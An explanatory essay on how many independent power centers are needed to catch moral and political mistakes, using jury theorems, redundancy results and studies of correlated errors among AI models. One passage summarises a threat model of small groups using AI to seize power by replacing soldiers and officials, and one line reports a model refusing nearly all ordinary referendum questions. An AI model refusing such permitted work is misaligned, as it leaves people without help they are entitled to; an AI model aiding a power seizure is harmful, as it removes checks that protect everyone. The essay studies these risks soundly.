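# How many independent power centers moral and political error correction requires

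## The question and the terms it uses

Many past societies made moral and political mistakes that few of their members recognized, and some later corrected them. Moral and political error correction is the process by which people notice such a mistake, come to agree that it is one, and stop it. Political theorists have long argued over how much this process depends on having several independent powers, each able to judge and act for itself. Advanced AI makes the question more pressing because it might leave most of the world's power with a very small number of actors. If two states or five AI developers held that power and all shared a moral mistake, who would notice it, and who could stop it?

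The Atlantic slave trade in 1750 is roughly such a case. Britain, France, Spain, Portugal and the Dutch Republic competed for trade and colonies, and all five profited from the slave trade. Their rivalry gave them reason to find fault with one another, but none of the five governments objected to the slave trade. Some people did see that slavery was wrong. Four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had objected to it in writing as early as 1688, but they had no control over any empire's ships.

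### Two states and five developers

The numbers two and five come from the AI industry as it stood in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top frontier developers, meaning the companies that build the most capable AI systems: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, compares them by computing capacity ("compute"), counted in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 run from about 1.74 million units for OpenAI down to 615,000 for SpaceXAI. (Whether OpenAI really led is uncertain, since the range for Google DeepMind goes from about 1 million to 2.5 million.)

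The United States and China are far ahead of other states in AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The gap between their models is much smaller. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of competing models, with a score of 1,503, while a model from the Chinese company ByteDance scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). The pace has not slowed since. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, and China's Alibaba launched one in the same period, according to *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) by the technology blog TecAdmin.

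None of this amounts to most of the world's power. The leading developers do not even use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*, though their share may grow much larger within a few years. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta are also among the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their compute from cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Counting by who trains the models therefore gives a different set of five actors than counting by who owns the chips.

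AI could reduce the number of actors whose judgment counts, partly by replacing the people rulers have always needed to help them. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how one person or a small group might use AI to seize power, notes that even a dictator today depends on personnel to apply military force and civil servants to run the government. These people can refuse or stall, so their judgment has some influence even where they have no vote. AI systems able to do the same work would remove that check. The report names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup, and it includes established democracies among the countries at risk.

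Power could also become concentrated in less dramatic ways. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, an essay on how many people ought to share power after a rapid advance in AI, gives the automation of labor as an example. If machines do most of the work, wealth may go to the owners of capital, which is distributed far more unequally than the ability to work. Or one country might come to dominate the rest, which would leave political power with its citizens or just its rulers. Fewer powerholders would probably have fewer value systems among them. Forethought also suspects that a handful of people who seized power together would be close-knit and from similar backgrounds, which would reduce the variety of judgment further than their small number alone implies.

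### Centers, vantage points and errors

A power center is an actor, such as a state, company or institution, that can decide and act on its own judgment without another's permission. Actors can meet this definition to different degrees. OpenAI, for example, sets its own policies but could not carry them out for long if the companies that own its machines switched them off.

A vantage point is a position from which someone can see a mistake that others miss. The number of vantage points can differ from the number of power centers. A state of a billion people is one power center, but it may contain thousands of vantage points (prisoners, nurses, conscripts, members of a minority faith), or in effect only one if nobody dares to say what they see. Five companies are five power centers, but their leaders may all think alike. Vantage points can also lie outside a power center. OpenAI's products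 serve around one billion users, according to Epoch AI, and many of them may be well placed to see what the company gets wrong, though being a user gives them no authority to change its policy.

Moral error needs two definitions because philosophers disagree about what makes a moral view wrong. On one account, a moral error is a value or practice that its holders would reject if they reasoned well and knew the facts, so they could, in principle, discover the error themselves. Moral realists, who think that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone believes, would call a value or practice an error if it is wrong regardless of what its holders think, even after ideal reflection. Realists therefore have to allow that everyone might reason well and still miss the truth, in which case adding more people to the discussion would not guarantee that the error is found.

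A political error is a bad ruler, law or policy, as judged by its results or by the people who live under it. Evidence of political error tends to arrive faster than evidence of moral error. A disastrous farm policy causes hunger within a year or two, but a society can hold a mistaken view of who counts as a person for centuries without any comparable signal, or at least without one that reaches the people in charge.

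Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs for a very long time and nobody can revise it any longer. The values need not be bad, but lock-in is dangerous because any error in them would stay. Lock-in also does not require a single ruler. Two powers that shared a mistake would produce the same result if nobody inside or outside could dislodge them.

### Noticing, deciding, correcting

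Error correction consists of three tasks, and the number of independent power centers required differs for each. Someone has to notice a possible mistake, then people have to judge whether it really is one, and then someone has to stop the practice.

Noticing favors large numbers. Suppose that each of N power centers has the same chance q of noticing a given mistake, and that whether one notices has no bearing on whether another does. A single center misses the mistake with probability 1 − q, and all N of them miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one notices is therefore

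1 − (1 − q)^N.

With q = 0.1, two centers give 19%, five give 41%, and fifty give 99.5%. Nobody has measured q for moral mistakes, so 0.1 is only a convenient figure, and a good deal hangs on it:

| Independent centers | Each notices with q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 19% | 75% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 97% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |

Five independent centers are plenty to catch a mistake that half of all centers would spot unaided. If only one center in a hundred would spot it, fifty centers will probably miss it, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching it. The worst moral errors of the past look more like the one-in-a-hundred kind, at least in their early centuries.

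All of this depends on independence. If five companies took their moral outlook from the same source, they would count as a single draw, and the chance of noticing an error would stay at 10% however many such companies there were. Real groups fall between full independence and a fully shared outlook, depending on their error correlation, the degree to which they are wrong on the same questions. Strictly, then, N is the number of independent viewpoints whose holders can speak up, and a single power can contain several of them. A state that lets fifty independent critics speak is better at noticing errors than five like-minded firms.

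The formula also leaves out false alarms. If each of fifty centers has a 10% chance of condemning a sound practice, then 99.5% of sound practices will be condemned by at least one center, and someone has to sort the true alarms from the false ones.

Engineers have worked out some numbers for that task. They build critical machines with spare units that do the same job, so that one failure does no harm. Two units are enough to detect a disagreement but not to settle it. For example, a navigator whose two chronometers differ by a minute knows that at least one is wrong but cannot tell which. With three, two good clocks can outvote a bad one.

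Three units are enough to handle one faulty unit if it shows everybody the same wrong reading. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to be sure of reaching agreement when f of them may tell different things to different listeners, so one such member requires a group of four. They pictured generals camped around a city who communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order, and the lieutenants tell one another what they heard. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered.

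A commander sends orders to two other generals, his lieutenants A and B. A receives an order to attack, then hears from B that the commander ordered a retreat. Either B is lying or the commander sent contradictory orders, and A can't tell which. Adding a fourth general, as a third lieutenant, solves this problem. Each lieutenant now has three reports of the order, the one he received directly and two relayed by the others, and he follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the two honest reports outweigh his. If the commander is the liar, all three lieutenants are honest, so they compare the same three reports and reach the same decision.

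The minimum of four generals applies when messages are unsigned. If every order carries an unforgeable signature, B can no longer invent an order, a commander who signs two contradictory orders reveals that he is a traitor, and three generals can tolerate one traitor. Published laws and audited accounts partly serve the same purpose in politics, which is a reason not to treat four as a fixed requirement for states.

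There is a more serious difficulty in carrying these results over to morals. Redundancy works where faults are rare and most of the units are sound. A moral mistake that a whole civilisation shares is the opposite case, since nearly every unit has the fault. With five centers and q = 0.1, the chance that three or more see the mistake unaided is under 1%, against the 41% chance that at least one does. A vote at that moment would almost certainly uphold the mistake. The lone center that sees it has to bring others round first, by argument, or by giving up the practice and letting them watch what happens. (Lamport and his co-authors proved something about agreement, besides, and a group can agree on a falsehood.)

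Correcting a mistaken practice takes the power to change it as well as the insight that it is wrong, so the number of centers needed depends on who runs the practice. If a single center runs it and sees the mistake, that center can correct it alone. If five centers each run their own version, one that sees the mistake can end only its own version, unless it has some power over the others. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, gives an example from AI that has the same structure, though it concerns safety more than morals. Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model out of concern over what the model could do, and Chatham House expects that less scrupulous developers may fill the gap in the market.

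Having many centers can hinder correction, even if they notice almost every mistake. Suppose a reform needs the consent of every center, and each consents independently with a probability of 90%. The reform will then pass 81% of the time with two centers, 59% with five, and about 0.5% with fifty.

### A few strong rivals, or many separate centers

One view is that a few strong rivals are enough. A strong rival can say unwelcome things and survive the response, and it can shelter people whom the other side would silence. A small group can also more easily agree to end a practice that no member wants to give up alone. The step away from a single ruler may matter more than any later one. Forethought describes a lone dictator among yes-men who depend on him entirely. It estimates that most of the benefit of having equals who disagree comes from moving from one powerholder to between ten and a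 hundred, or from one ideologically uniform group to several. Adding centers also has dangers. Chatham House warns that in a fragmented AI market some countries could use a lack of safeguards as a selling point, and that states whose systems no longer depend on one another may feel less restraint about attacking them.

The opposing answer is that correction needs many loosely coupled centers, connected enough to learn from one another but not so closely that they all copy the same choice at once. Its supporters can point to the table above, where two or five centers do badly on any mistake that is hard to see. Chatham House also gives this answer some support, since it expects a lower risk of groupthink in an AI market less dominated by two countries and a few firms. Forethought, on assumptions it calls very rough, puts the best number of powerholders between ten thousand and a million.

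Much of the disagreement is about which faults rivals look for in each other. A state gains by exposing a fault that its rival has and it does not. Raising a fault that both have is awkward, because the rival can make the same accusation in return, so rivals may be worst at finding the mistakes they share. A defender of a few strong powers can reply that this holds only until one of them finds that it can do without the practice and can then criticize the other for it.

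## Independent judgment and the effective number of judges

After someone raises an alarm, the others have to decide whether it is sound. The oldest mathematical result about this task is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. It concerns a group that votes by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. (Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers; Condorcet took for granted that the question at hand does.) The theorem has two premises, according to Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*:

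- Independence: whether one judge is right has no bearing on whether another is.
- Competence: every judge has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.

If both hold, adding judges two at a time (to avoid ties) makes the majority more likely to be right, and that probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

When p = 0.6, a majority of three judges is right with probability 0.648. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The probability of a correct majority rises to 0.683 with five judges and to about 0.98 with 101. In a large group, the share of correct votes settles close to 60%, so the majority is almost never wrong.

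Two judges who settle disagreements by coin toss are right no more often than one. If each is independently right 60% of the time, they are both right 36% of the time, both wrong 16% of the time, and split the other 48%. The coin picks the right answer in half of the splits, so the pair is right 36% + 24% = 60% of the time.

When p is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. At p = 0.4, one judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of three 35%, a majority of five 32%, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. This is the worrying case for moral error, because a vote among the slave-trading powers of 1750 would have upheld the trade, and adding more governments like them would have made that result more certain. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that anyone who knew they were usually wrong could do better by reversing their judgments, but people who share a moral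 mistake generally don't know that they do.

### Separate work and shared mistakes

Judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. Software engineers learned this when they tried to make programs more reliable through redundancy. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority's output. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, both will fail on only one input in a million.

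Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the output with that of a separate program they had good reason to trust.

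Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on under 1% of the million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their own observed rates. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the failures didn't come from one university's teaching. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.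 Some parts of the problem seem to have been difficult for everybody.

Knight and Leveson had tested versions of only one small program, mostly written by people with little professional experience, so they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, which led to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, agreed in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers should not simply assume that versions fail independently. The question matters again because language models have made extra versions easy to write, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, though versions written by similar models may share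 more mistakes than the students' did.

### Why the two premises conflict

The programmers' result is an example of a general problem with Condorcet's premises. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that whatever makes the independence premise plausible makes the competence premise implausible, and vice versa.

1. Judges have common influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared language and concepts, and even the heat of the courtroom. If the evidence misleads one juror, it has probably misled the others too, so their errors are correlated even if they vote in secret.
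2. To restore independence, hold all the common influences fixed. Consider only this defendant, this evidence and this courtroom. What still varies is private, such as whether a juror slept badly, so one juror's mistake no longer tells us anything about another's.
3. Competence now has to hold for this particular case. Suppose that an innocent defendant happens to look exactly like the murderer on the security camera. Each juror will probably convict, so p is well below one half.
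4. To restore competence, average over all the cases a juror might face. Most evidence isn't misleading, so jurors are right more often than not.
5. But averaging over cases lets the common influences vary again, and the errors are correlated as before.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, points out that it is easy to miss that independence and competence aren't justified together if we think of a single case when defending independence and of cases in general when defending competence. Dietrich adds that nobody can check whether the judges are competent on a single case. To do so, one would have to know whether the evidence points away from the truth, which requires already knowing the truth.

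Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, proved a version of the theorem that avoids the conflict. They still assume that judges are independent within each fixed case, but they require less competence. Judges may be worse than chance in some cases, as long as cases where a judge has a 0.7 chance of being right are at least as common as cases where the chance is 0.3, cases with a 0.6 chance are at least as common as those with 0.4, and so on for every such pair. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones under these assumptions, but they do not approach certainty unless no case is misleading. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances favor the truth, plus half the share in which they favor neither side.

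Suppose that three in four questions are easy, and each judge has a 0.7 probability of answering them correctly. The rest are misleading, and each judge's probability of answering those correctly is 0.3. Each judge's average accuracy is still 0.6.

| Judges | All questions equally hard (p = 0.6) | One question in four misleading (average 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.642 |
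| 5 | 0.683 | 0.668 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.75 |

With five judges, the two columns show nearly the same accuracy. Going from five judges to an unlimited number improves accuracy by 32 percentage points if Condorcet's premises hold, but by only 8 if one question in four is misleading, because large crowds get almost every misleading question wrong, and only those questions.

The repaired theorem still requires judges of equal competence. If competence varies, adding judges can make a majority vote less accurate, even if they are better than chance. A judge who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two colleagues who are right 60% of the time, because that vote is right only 79% of the time. This makes it difficult to argue from jury theorems for more power centers, since any new centers may be worse judges than the existing ones.

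Dietrich and Spiekermann's version is kinder to discussion than Condorcet's. Discussion makes people's errors more alike, which counts against it if independence is all that matters. In the repaired theorem, the pooled evidence becomes part of the fixed circumstances, so it does no damage to independence, and it usually makes each judge more competent. (Usually, because people can also pool misleading evidence or rally behind a bad leader.)

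### Following a leader

The statistician Philip Boland analysed the effect of such a leader in 1989, as Dietrich and Spiekermann report. Suppose one judge, no wiser than the rest, announces an opinion first. Each of the others copies the leader with probability f, and otherwise votes on their own judgment, which is right with probability p.

If the leader is wrong, a follower votes correctly only by not copying and then being right, which has probability (1 − f)p. A very large crowd will outvote a mistaken leader if this is above one half, which means

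f < 1 − 1/(2p).

If each person judging alone is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), a large crowd can reliably correct the leader's mistakes only if people copy the leader less than about 17% of the time. If they copy 10% of the time, each still has a 54% chance of being right when the leader is wrong, and a large enough crowd will almost certainly correct the mistake. If they copy 20% of the time, that chance drops to 48%, and a large enough crowd will almost certainly repeat the mistake. The crowd is then right only when the leader is, which is 60% of the time, the same as one person judging alone.

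More competent judges can copy more often, up to a tolerable limit of 44% of the time at p = 0.9. But people are most tempted to defer to someone else on hard questions, where p is only slightly above one half and the tolerable amount of copying is close to zero.

### The effective number

Let ρ stand for the error correlation between any two judges. Two judges with p = 0.6 who err independently are both wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of questions. In general, the share is

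(1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p),

which comes to about 26% at ρ = 0.4 and 40% at ρ = 1, where each is wrong whenever the other is.

It would be useful to know how many fully independent judges a correlated group is worth. For an average of estimates, there is a simple answer. Suppose that n judges each estimate some quantity, such as the number of people a policy would harm. Each estimate has variance σ² around the truth, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The average of the n estimates then has variance

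(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With m independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Judges | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 | at ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2.5 |

As n grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, because averaging removes only the part of each judge's error that the others don't share. At ρ = 0.4 the ceiling is 2.5, which is the effective number for just three judges with a correlation of 0.1. Five AI developers whose errors had a correlation of 0.4 would be worth fewer than two independent ones. Lowering their correlation to 0.1 would raise the effective number far more than adding any number of developers with the same correlation of 0.4.

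The formula leaves out errors that everyone makes in the same direction every time. If all the judges count only half of the victims because they don't regard the rest as people, their average count will also be half the true number. That error is a bias and adds nothing to the variance, so the effective number of judges could be large even when the whole group is badly wrong.

### What correlation does to a majority

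The effective number describes the variance of an average and can be a poor guide to how often a majority is right. Even a correlation that looks negligible can ruin a majority vote if it all comes from one source. In the crowd that copies its leader 20% of the time, any two followers both copy the leader on the same question only 4% of the time, so the correlation between their votes is 0.04. The formula then gives a ceiling of 25 independent judges, and a majority of 25 independent judges with p = 0.6 would be right about 85% of the time. But the crowd's majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single judge.

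The economist Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusions can still hold when votes are correlated, if the average correlation stays below a certain bound. According to Kaniovski's summary in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2008), this bound is lower for larger groups.

Kaniovski's results show that enlarging a correlated jury can make it less accurate. His first theorem covers juries in which votes are correlated between pairs of jurors, with no additional dependence among three or more. If each juror is right with probability 0.6 and the correlation is 0.2, his formula gives an accuracy of 0.619 for three jurors, 0.613 for five and 0.594 for seven, so seven jurors do slightly worse than one. Positive correlation makes lopsided votes more common in both directions, which turns some narrow correct majorities into large wrong ones. Adding jurors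 helps again beyond a certain size, but the theorem allows only weak correlations in juries that large.

Kaniovski's second theorem, by contrast, describes another pattern of votes, with the same competence and pairwise correlation, in which the correlation doesn't affect how often the majority is right. Three jurors with p = 0.75 reach the right majority decision 84% of the time if they are independent. If their votes have a correlation of 0.2, that figure could be anywhere between 70% and 90%. The low end is worse than one juror alone, and the high end is better than three independent jurors. Measuring only the correlation between pairs of judges is therefore not enough to predict how well their majority will do.

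Pivato (2017) reached a more hopeful result in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*. He proved that, under majority rule and many other voting rules, a large crowd can still be almost certain to find the right answer if the average covariance between voters' errors shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows. (Covariance is correlation before scaling by the size of the errors.) A voter's errors can be strongly correlated with their neighbors' errors, as long as they are nearly independent of almost everyone else's.

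How widely errors are correlated can greatly change the effective number of judges. If each of a million people has an error correlation of 0.4 with 100 others and of zero with the rest, the denominator of the effective number is 1 + 100 × 0.4 = 41, so the million are equivalent to about 24,000 independent judges. If everyone had a correlation of 0.4 with everyone else, they would be equivalent to 2.5. Errors in opposite directions are better still because they cancel.

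Pivato's theorem has a second condition, which is harder to meet for moral questions. Each voter's judgment, averaged over that voter's random errors, has to point to the correct answer. When a whole society shares a blind spot, most of its members fail this condition. Their judgments are also all correlated through the language, law and religion they grew up with, so the average covariance doesn't shrink as the society grows. His result therefore supports having many separate societies more than having many people in one society.

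### Noticing when blind spots are shared

Noticing a mistake takes only one center, so correlation affects it differently. If each center has a 10% chance of noticing a mistake, as before, a correlation of 0.3 raises the probability that two centers both miss it from 0.81 to 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.837. The chance that at least one notices therefore falls from 19% to about 16%.

For more than two centers, the correlation alone doesn't determine the answer, so we also need an assumption about its source. A natural assumption is that some mistakes are easier to see than others. Each mistake has its own visibility, which is the chance that any given center notices it. Given that visibility, the centers notice or miss the mistake independently. This has the same structure as Dietrich and Spiekermann's fixed cases and the programmers' hard inputs.

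The beta-binomial model, a standard tool in statistics, draws each mistake's visibility from a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers between 0 and 1. Its two parameters follow from the average chance of noticing, q, and the correlation:

a = q(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − q)(1/ρ − 1).

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, a is about 0.233 and b is 2.1. The chance that all N centers miss a mistake is the product of N fractions,

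b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1).

For five centers, the chance that none notices is 0.9 × 0.93 × 0.946 × 0.956 × 0.963, or about 0.73, so the chance that at least one notices is about 27%.

| Centers | At least one notices if independent | At least one notices if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
| 5 | 41% | 27% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 55% |

The more centers have missed a mistake, the more likely the next one is to miss it too, with the probability approaching 1. This is because a mistake that dozens of centers have missed is probably one of the hard ones. In this model, about four mistakes in ten are so hard that any given center has less than a 1% chance of noticing them. A 95% chance of catching a mistake requires 29 centers if they are independent, but about 650,000 at a correlation of 0.3.

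Adding centers still helps with noticing mistakes more than the effective number would suggest. Fifty centers with a correlation of 0.3 have an effective number of about 3.2, but they notice 55% of mistakes, as the table shows, while 3.2 independent centers would notice only 29%. Where one dissenter is enough, extra centers keep raising the chance of noticing a mistake, though slowly.

This depends on the mistakes being visible to somebody. Suppose instead that 73% of mistakes are invisible from within the shared outlook, and that each center notices any of the remaining 27% with probability 0.37. The average chance of noticing is still 10% and the correlation is still 0.3. Two centers again catch 16% of mistakes, and five catch 24%, which is close to the figure in the table. But fifty catch only 27%, and adding more centers with the same outlook cannot raise that figure. It would be very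 hard to tell the two cases apart by observing only two or five centers. If the second case holds, only centers that do not share the outlook can raise the ceiling.

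## How independent today's AI models and developers are

Researchers can measure error correlation among AI models far more easily than among governments, because hundreds of models can answer the same thousand questions. The results matter for political error correction if leaders come to rely on AI advice, since models with the same blind spots would pass them on to everyone who asks. The results are weaker evidence about the models' owners, who may agree or disagree for reasons unrelated to their models.

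### Nine models worth two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, of which four are American, two Chinese and one French. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common human label as the right answer. By that standard, the models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

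The mean error correlation between two models was 0.39, which gives the nine models an effective number of 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise it above about 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. When Kohli simulated nine models with the same individual error patterns but independent errors, their majority was right about 94% of the time. Differences in the pairs' difficulty, measured by how much the human labelers disagreed, explained only about 7% of the gap.

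The nine models all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Independent models of the same quality would almost never all be wrong on the same pair.

Choosing models from different companies hardly reduced the correlation. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral (French) and DeepSeek (Chinese). When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step before answering, the correlation rose to 0.46.

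People judged more independently than the models on the same test. For each pair of sentences, Kohli simulated ten people by drawing ten labels at random from the hundred human ones. Their effective number was 5.8, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. On two other sets of questions, the effective numbers were 4.8 and 4.0 for people and 2.4 and 2.5 for the models.

This comparison probably makes people look more independent than they are. Kohli treated the answer most labelers gave as correct, so any mistake most of them shared went undetected. That includes moral errors shared by a whole society. Kohli also drew new labels for every pair, so the ten simulated people don't correspond to real individuals, and the figures can't show whether particular people tend to make the same mistakes.

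### Better models share more mistakes

Kohli's nine models predate the late-2026 frontier, but the evidence so far suggests that more capable models think less independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 exam questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent models would probably agree more often than chance. But more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

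Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on another task, choosing the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly in 91–93% of 400 examples. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

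Hossain and colleagues also tested five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used two styles of prompt with each model, making ten judges. These judges were much less accurate than the frontier models, but their errors were less alike.

| Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten simulated people | 0.08 | 5.8 |
| Nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
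| Ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The first two rows come from Kohli's sentence task and the others from choosing between responses, so small differences between the two groups of rows mean little.

The last row shows that weak judges can add independence to a group of strong ones, but this didn't always lead to better decisions. The mixed group's majority was right on 91.5% of the 400 examples, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of 300 examples, about safety, the frontier models were not much more accurate than the small ones, and the mixed group did best, with 71% against 68%.

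It isn't clear why the strongest models share so many errors. They may get only the hardest questions wrong, but the correlation on the 400 examples barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models found each example. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. Accurate models would all be marked wrong on those questions, which would make their errors look more correlated than they are.

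### When the right answer loses the vote

A majority vote among AI models can reject a correct answer that some of them gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 43 questions. The models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so their votes were concentrated on one option.

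Random guessing would produce about the same figure as the 98.4% reported. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. On 22 of the questions that the majority got wrong, only one to three models were right, fewer than the average of almost four expected from guessing, so they may just have been lucky. On the remaining 21 or so, at least four models were right but were outvoted.

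Following the best model would have worked better than voting, but the researchers knew which model was best only because they had the right answers. People who disagree about a moral question have no answer key, so they might be unable to tell whether one dissenter among fifteen has found a real mistake.

Correlation can also cause a whole group to miss the same thing. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms used language models to rank the same applicants and each interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings had been random and independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20 firms. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% were. Some of these rejections were presumably correct, but applicants whom the models misjudged in the same way had little chance of a different judgment from another firm.

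### Moral and political agreement

Without an answer key, researchers can measure how often models agree on moral questions but not how often they are wrong together. They can't work out the effective number of independent models from agreement alone. Two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree 82% of the time, because both are usually right.

Chinese and American models give similar answers to surveys about values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires and compared their answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. The first questionnaire covered moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and the second asked whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. All 20 models answered more like the American respondents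 than the Chinese ones. A model's country of origin made no detectable difference on the first questionnaire, and on the second its effect was about a tenth as large as the overall tilt toward American answers. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, changed the result only slightly.

Political questionnaires show a similar pattern. In the single-author preprint *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked 66 models from five countries the policy questions that Swiss parliamentary candidates answer for voters. The models clustered left of the average member of parliament, and their country of origin did not predict their positions. Agreement was 92.3% among leading models from 19 families, compared with 88.6% among Swiss politicians of the same party.

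They agreed much less about actual laws. Barmettler also asked nine models to vote on 48 Swiss referenda, but left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the comparison because it refused to answer nearly all the questions in the main version of the test. GPT-5.4 matched the Swiss public's vote on 98% of the referenda, though it may have memorized some of the results. Grok matched it on 60%, mainly because it voted yes only three times. Models can apparently share general principles and still decide differently on specific proposals.

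AI models also disagree on some moral dilemmas. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five frontier models all gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 moral scenarios. The other 21 were mostly cases that philosophers dispute too, such as torturing a suspect to find a ticking bomb. Matching verdicts may also rest on different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that frontier models agreed with most human judges on ethical cases but gave a different mix of moral reasons.

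Models differ more on tests that force a choice between two values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) put over 300,000 such choices to twelve frontier models and found consistent differences in priorities between model families. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models rely on different moral concerns, and that the differences grow as the models become more capable. Factual errors show the opposite trend, so a correlation measured on exam questions may not hold for morals.

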